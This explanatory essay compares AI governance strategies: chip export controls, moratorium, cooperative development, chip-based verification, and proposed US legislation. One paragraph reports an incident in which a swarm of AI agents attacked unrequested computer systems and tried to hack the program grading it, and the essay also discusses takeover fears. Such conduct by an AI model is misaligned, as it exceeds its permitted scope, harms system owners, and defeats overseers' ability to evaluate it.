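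The chip controls are easier to enforce than CoCom's, which covered thousands of products from many companies, but they have two disadvantages. The Soviet Union traded relatively little with the West, whereas China is a huge market for chips and the main supplier of refined rare earths. CoCom's members also agreed to its lists, while senators have proposed a bill to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. Allies that comply only under pressure have a reason to develop products without American technology.

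Epoch AI forecasts that China's shortage of memory will ease before the end of the decade, but that its lack of advanced lithography machines will last longer. Both forecasts assume that the governments concerned keep blocking sales. The United States has already reversed itself twice, agreeing to allow sales of the H20 chip in July 2025 and the H200 that December.

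## When does each strategy do better, and can they be combined?

Norms have spread most easily where following them required little sacrifice, and chip controls have delayed China without stopping it. Which strategy is more likely to work depends largely on how soon very capable AI arrives and how hard it is to make such AI do what people intend, which researchers call alignment.

### Time and difficulty

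In 2024 a team of AI governance researchers rated three strategies against those two conditions. Two of the strategies rely on shared rules. Under *cooperative development*, governments regulate AI at home and coordinate abroad, so that careful developers stay ahead and build defences before dangerous systems spread. A *global moratorium* stops development above a certain level of capability. The third strategy, *strategic advantage*, is a bid for decisive control in which the United States or a small group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position.

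The table roughly summarizes the ratings. "Time" means the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task.

| Time left | Alignment easy | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three years or less | Probably a moratorium | Probably a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Up to five years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
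| Five to twenty years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, sometimes strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| More than twenty years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If AI is decades away, laws and safety research have time to mature, so the researchers prefer cooperation however hard alignment is. Cooperation also has the fewest dangers of its own, because no single project can go wrong for everybody. If only a few years remain and alignment is easy, the main danger is that somebody else misuses AI, and a dominant, well-run project could prevent that. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody could control the result. If AI arrives almost at once, there is no time to prepare for misuse or war, even if alignment is easy.

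The researchers assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. They say that governments would adopt cooperative policies most readily and a moratorium least readily, but they leave this out of the ratings. This simplifies the table but omits much of what people disagree about. Suppose a moratorium would work 60 per cent of the time if adopted, but has only a 10 per cent chance of adoption. It would succeed 6 per cent of the time. A bid for control with a 20 per cent chance of working and a 50 per cent chance of adoption would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The moratorium also rates best when time is shortest, which is when governments have least time to negotiate one.

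The researchers also claim that moving from cooperation to control is easier than the reverse. A government that starts by cooperating can later tighten its rules into a moratorium, or bid for control if talks fail. But if it starts with a bid for control, it drives its rivals into a race, and they will be slow to trust it afterwards.

This seems broadly right, though nuclear history suggests that returning from rivalry to cooperation is slow rather than impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit testing in 1963, after fourteen years as nuclear rivals. Switching from cooperation to control can also be difficult, because a country that has spent two years negotiating may no longer have the lead it began with.

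### What has changed since 2024

The shortest timeline the researchers considered had AI arriving in 2027, now a few weeks away. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people have shortened their timelines this autumn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who once thought it unlikely that a small team could outcompete the world, warns that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. In 2024 the researchers listed him as a supporter of cooperative development.

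These forecasts could easily be wrong. The best public models still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its own staff. But the forecasts make the top two rows of the table much more relevant than they were, and cooperative development does not come first in either.

An incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face also adds evidence about alignment. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but the incident alarmed Amodei. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over much of the internet. The incident is evidence against the view that alignment is easy, but it doesn't show that alignment is very hard, since developers can learn from failures they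 can see.

The heads of the leading AI companies now ask for limits that only campaigners wanted in 2024, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. America's short lead in AI makes strategic advantage harder to achieve than supporters of that strategy hoped.

### Policies that help under most strategies

Someone who doesn't know how much time is left can still look for policies that are useful in most cases. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes nine "strategic visions" of how the world might get through the arrival of powerful AI. The visions differ in whether companies or governments control AI, and in whether one project or many develop it. According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course outline that includes the report, each vision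 is rated for feasibility and for three dangers: AI takeover, war, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost every vision. A leader needs to stop thieves from copying its models, and so does a group of companies that has agreed to slow down, because a thief would not be bound by the agreement. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival that cannot steal a leader's work has more reason to attack the leader.

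A larger American lead over China is much less widely useful than cybersecurity, because it looks less valuable in strategies that try to preserve an international balance of power. Outside evaluators are probably closer to cybersecurity in how widely useful they are, since a government that wins control needs to know whether its AI is safe just as much as the parties to a treaty do.

### A worked comparison

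Nobody knows how likely norm-building or control is to succeed, but we can use invented numbers to see which odds matter most. Suppose a government estimates that each step has the chance of success shown in this table, provided the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Norm-building | Chance | Decisive control | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough developers and states adopt the norm | 80% | Gain a decisive position | 30% |
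| The critical states follow | 40% | Keep it | 70% |
| Negotiators write clear rules | 80% | Use it well | 60% |
| Inspectors detect breaches | 70% | Give it up or answer to others | 70% |
| Governments penalise breaches | 70% | | |
| **All steps succeed** | **12.5%** | **All steps succeed** | **8.8%** |

Norm-building is more likely to succeed here, even though it requires an extra step. Control would do better if the chance of gaining a decisive position rose above 43 per cent, or if the chance that the critical states follow fell below 28 per cent. Harder alignment would make control much less likely to succeed, because the leader must rely on its own AI. If the chance of using the position well fell from 60 to 30 per cent, control would succeed only 4.4 per cent of the time.

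If the government tried both strategies at once and neither attempt affected the other, at least one would succeed about 20 per cent of the time (1 − 0.875 × 0.912 ≈ 0.20). But a bid for control alarms the states whose support is needed for the norm. If it halves the chance that norm-building succeeds, the combined chance falls to 14.5 per cent, which is still better than the 12.5 per cent from norm-building alone. If it cuts that chance to a quarter of its original value, the combined chance is 11.7 per cent, and the government would have done better not to seek control. Trying both is better than norm-building alone only if norm-building keeps more than about a third of its original chance of success.

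A bid for control might also start a war. In the case where the bid halves the odds that norm-building succeeds, a 14 per cent chance of a war that ruined both strategies would cancel the bid's benefit.

The government could instead negotiate first and seek control only if the talks failed. If the delay halved the chance of gaining control, the combined chance of success would be 16.4 per cent, which is better than trying both at once. Negotiating first remains better unless the delay cuts the chance of gaining control by about three-quarters or more. This supports the researchers' advice to begin with cooperation. However, the comparison assumes that rivals do not mistake preparations for seeking control later for an attempt to seize it now. A government that stockpiles chips and guards its research in case talks fail looks much like one that has already decided to race.

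### Many small steps instead of one act

Several proposals are meant to provide the benefits of control without one actor taking it. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts that humanity needs a large change of course, but he wants many institutions to bring it about piece by piece. In his example, an "AI immune system", companies and governments would make the whole internet much more secure and install devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any computers that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One group might design the devices and others install them, each in its own territory.

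A single company that imposed this system on the world would be carrying out a pivotal act. Critch thinks a shared process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. It would also cause less of the fear and mistrust that he expects a company planning a pivotal act to provoke. He does not predict that a shared process will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded gentle only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked of burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Another reader asked whether a system in the United States would fire at a computer in China or Russia. A third argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be so complex that the AI could probably hack it.

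Yudkowsky's objection is strong when countries refuse to take part, because the others must then either tolerate a gap or use force. It is weaker against the early steps, because a country that secures its own networks makes itself safer whatever its neighbours do, much as Croatia did by clearing its mines. This gives the shared process an advantage over a pivotal act, which achieves nothing until it is complete. But the pulse devices come at the end of that process and need almost as much agreement as a treaty.

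### Chips in return for keeping rules

Control of a chokepoint can also give countries a reason to accept a norm. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe AI with countries that might otherwise miss out. Together they would also keep chips from non-members, so that no country could gain by ignoring the rules.

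The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme, under which the United States helped other countries use nuclear power for peaceful purposes. Its record is mixed. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check civilian nuclear plants. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. A country could likewise accept chips, break the rules and keep the chips. Its suppliers could then stop selling to it, which would hurt it more each year as its old chips became outdated.

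The offer of conditional access to chips would probably appeal most to countries with money and electricity but no chip industry. It is less attractive to China, whose government has lately been restricting imports of American chips that the United States was willing to sell. The offer could therefore bring many countries into an agreement and still leave out China, whose absence matters most. It also works only while the chokepoint in chip supply lasts, and the United States has weakened its bargaining position by approving large sales without asking for safety rules in return.

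### Using chips to check an agreement

Chips could help with verification, which is poor for AI at present. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. A developer would keep records of each large training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to check that the recorded training produced the saved weights. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

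A simpler method would show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. Amodei supports this bill and two others on export controls.

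Such methods work only on chips that have them, and smugglers have probably already taken hundreds of thousands of chips without them into China. Checks on training runs would also miss part of the present danger, because a company can speed up its research by running many copies of a model it has already trained. Inspectors would find this harder than training to distinguish from serving customers. Imperfect checks could still be useful. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs, each side needs only modest confidence that the other is holding back.

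### A moratorium that states enforce

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how they were used. States would enforce the rules against anyone who kept building, inside the coalition or outside it.

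MIRI's plan starts with the two countries that matter most, avoiding the mistake of the nuclear test ban, which gave 44 countries a veto. MIRI accepted that governments did not yet have the will to adopt the plan, and that new ways of developing AI could make its limits less effective. Banning research is probably the hardest part, because ideas are much harder to control than chips.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, makes an agreement like MIRI's one step in a sequence. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence anyway. It should then go as slowly as it can without losing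 its lead, while trying to slow China down.

Lifland's plan follows the order that did best in the worked comparison, but adds a pause before the talks. The pause uses up part of the lead that the fallback relies on. Chinese models are perhaps two to ten months behind, so American negotiators would have less time than they have needed for any major arms treaty. A pause might make China more willing to talk, but it might also persuade Chinese leaders that they only need to wait.

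### A leading developer asks for binding rules

On 30 November 2026 Amodei tried to turn his earlier call for a slowdown into a plan for American law. It has five parts, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
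2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with access much like an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

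Amodei's plan combines rules for American companies with an attempt to hold back China. He wants the rules set in law because a voluntary norm fails if even one company ignores it. A law would deal with that problem inside the United States, but for China he relies mainly on control. He wants strict limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese use of data centres abroad, and better protection against theft and distillation. He also supports talks with China on safety, so he is seeking cooperation from a rival he wants to hold back.

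The controls may give American companies more time to slow down, but Lifland doubts the plan can succeed without an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows.

Anthropic has taken some small steps alone, which goes further than promising to act if others do. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

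Forecasters have tried to estimate how long such waits would delay AI progress. Lifland's median estimate is that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is somewhat too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

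The delay can be longer than the wait because each late model also delays its successor. It is not much longer because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. If they are roughly right, the 60-day rule would provide about four months of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. His fifth principle, the vaguest of the five, would have to provide most of the rest.

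Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he himself wants to stop the car. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's example pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. If he is right that even the best practices are far from adequate, the better practices don't make up for the racing.

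### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, objects for the opposite reason. In September he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He wanted to discipline developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, rather than through official approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

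When Amodei published his five principles, Sacks called them regulatory capture. He wrote that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that small companies that make many specialised models could not (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $40 million.

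The argument depends on which companies the law covers. Sacks had already attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He said the leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). This is a good objection to that threshold, because computing gets cheaper and more startups will cross a fixed threshold every year. Congress could address it by setting the threshold higher and raising it over time.

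But it could not keep raising the threshold indefinitely. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. GLM-5.3 showed that a model some months behind the leaders can still be dangerous when hackers use it. A threshold high enough to spare every startup might therefore miss some dangerous models.

Two features of Amodei's plan also count against the charge of capture. Companies that write their own rules usually want protection in return, such as immunity from lawsuits or a ban on stricter state laws. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that obeying the new law should not shield a company from liability, and that states should remain free to go further in most areas. He wants regulation as well as liability because he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz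 agrees, because liability alone does not give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages cannot make it fully account for a catastrophe that would cost more.

Anthropic would probably find the rules easier to meet than most of its competitors would, because it has already adopted several of them, so its support may be partly self-interested. But a rule can still be good if it helps the company that backs it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Legislators could start from Amodei's principles and get the thresholds from people who don't work for an AI company.

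The other leading companies have moved in the same direction. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before AI crosses each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. But no new laws had been passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

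That may change when Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects them to try to regulate AI and expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which would require many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar Stanton also interviewed, thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing how inaction hurt them in the midterm elections.
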